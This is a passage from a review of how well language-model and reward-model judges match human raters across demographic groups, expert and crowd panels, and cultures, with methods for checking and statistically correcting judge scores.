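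*Reward Model Perspectives* reports a similar failure with reward models, which act as judges during training. The study used seven reward models to score each possible answer to Pew questions, then converted the scores into a distribution of opinions. Adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt had little effect and did not reliably bring a model closer to that group's opinions.

Ranking the demographic groups by how well each of the seven models matched their opinions gave similar results, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models, rising to 0.83 for political parties and 0.91 for income groups. Swapping one of these reward models for another would therefore be a weak test of neutrality. The models were closest to Americans from the South and people with less formal education, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues' judges were closest to people with college degrees.

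The difference may come from the tasks, or from the reward models giving fairly even scores. The reward models also matched people on low incomes well and people with extreme political views badly, which resembles the pattern Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in language models with evenly spread answers. Fairly even scores could explain both the ranking and why all seven reward models shared it.

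### Experts and crowdworkers

How closely a language-model judge agrees with people can depend on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that two panels had rated separately. The scores of one judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers.

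One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and both panels were reliable by the usual measure, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The judge's limitations don't explain its lower agreement with the crowdworkers either. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Compared with the smallest judge, one 64 times larger agreed much more with the experts but hardly more with the crowdworkers.

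The experts and crowdworkers seem to have rated different things when they scored sixteen systems' summaries of the same 100 articles. The experts' ratings varied with the system that wrote the summary, while the crowdworkers' varied with the article and showed no detectable difference between systems. The experts' ratings are clearly more useful for comparing systems. This doesn't prove that experts have better judgment, because they rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone.

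If Ali and colleagues had validated GPT-4o-mini against a few hundred of their participants, its agreement with them might have been much lower, or lower for some groups than for others. Few existing datasets would let researchers check this. Narayanan examined 13 collections used to validate judges, and only the news summaries allowed the comparison item by item.

### Cultural knowledge

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with people from the communities that AI-generated stories were meant to portray. Nineteen representatives of five African communities used a 0–100 scale to score how well 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes fitted their own communities. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories.

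| Community | Correlation between judges and representatives |
|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26 to 0.40 |

None of the AmaXhosa correlations was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With about 40 stories per community, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.47 to be significant, so the judges may still have had some weak ability with the AmaXhosa stories. Any such ability was much weaker than for the Luo stories. Disagreement among the representatives doesn't explain the difference, since the Luo and AmaXhosa representatives agreed among themselves about equally well. One story described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food.

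The judges also scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than the representatives did, who gave them an average of only 24.5. The representatives disagreed about which stories were worst, so the low correlation is hard to interpret. It is clearer that they found the stories poor overall, and the judges missed this. A single validation score for "African stories" would not have shown any of these results.

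*JuICE* (2026) suggests that language-model judges overlook many cultural and linguistic errors that people notice. For this benchmark, 44 native speakers helped to mark such errors in 1,050 responses written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51, and no judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found. Judges did best on language mistakes and false statements about a culture. They were worst at noticing that essential context was missing, and even the strongest found only 19 to 31 percent of those errors.

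Many of these errors seem plausible to an outsider. A story set in Bangladesh might put its characters in a coffee shop when a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Giving one judge definitions and examples of such errors raised the share of them it found from 34 to 39 percent, but also produced more false alarms. The researchers warn against comparing countries by these scores, because the errors in some countries' responses were harder to spot.

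Such blind spots would have the opposite effect from the lean in the unemployment example. If Bangladeshi raters taught a model to choose the tea stall, a judge that didn't mark down the coffee shop would score the model no higher for the change. Researchers would conclude that the raters' feedback had made no difference.

### Checking and correcting a judge

Control answers are easy to produce, and researchers could improve on using one per side by writing matched pairs, such as two arguments for and against rent caps with the same length, tone and quality of evidence. A neutral judge should give both the same quality score. Khetan and Khetan suggest pairing each scenario with its mirror image and reversing the scale so that left is negative, which would reveal a lean toward high or low numbers. Both trainer groups should approve the controls first, since people may disagree about what counts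 as balanced. The main drawback is that controls usually take an obvious side, while two tuned copies of one model may differ only in emphasis, so a judge could score the controls fairly and still favor one side when scoring the models' real answers.

Researchers should therefore also check the judge on the answers it will score. Members of both groups would rate a sample of answers from each model without knowing who trained it, and the researchers would report how closely the judge agrees with each group on each model. If the judge matches group A equally well on both models but matches group B much worse on the model group B trained, its scores will understate any merit group B sees in that model.

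On questions with a definite answer, these checks can also correct the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for this:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. In the unemployment example, the judge's sensitivity is 0.929 for the A-model and 0.90 for the B-model, and its specificity is 0.70 for the A-model and 0.80 for the B-model. Correcting each model's score with its own figures gives 70 percent for both, which removes the false gap.

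Checking the judge once and using the same figures for both models saves money but can distort the comparison. If the researchers in this example pooled the checks, the gap would grow from 5 points to about 7.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that pooling can also reverse a result. In a case study with biology questions, judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong for one model than for another. A correction that ignored this difference confidently favored the less accurate model.

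Separate checks take a lot of human work. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 5-point difference in the judge's errors, people would have to check about 840 answers from each model. Crayton tried a correction based on 48 checked answers per prompt and estimated a difference of 3.2 points, with an uncertainty range of −14.6 to +19.7. At 840 answers per model, the judge saves little human work, since people could detect a real 5-point difference in accuracy without it by checking about 1,300. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

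Reporting each judge's results separately takes almost no extra work. If three judges put the A-model ahead by 8, ahead by 1 and behind by 4, readers should see all three numbers as well as the average of 1.7, because the disagreement shows that the result depends on the judge.
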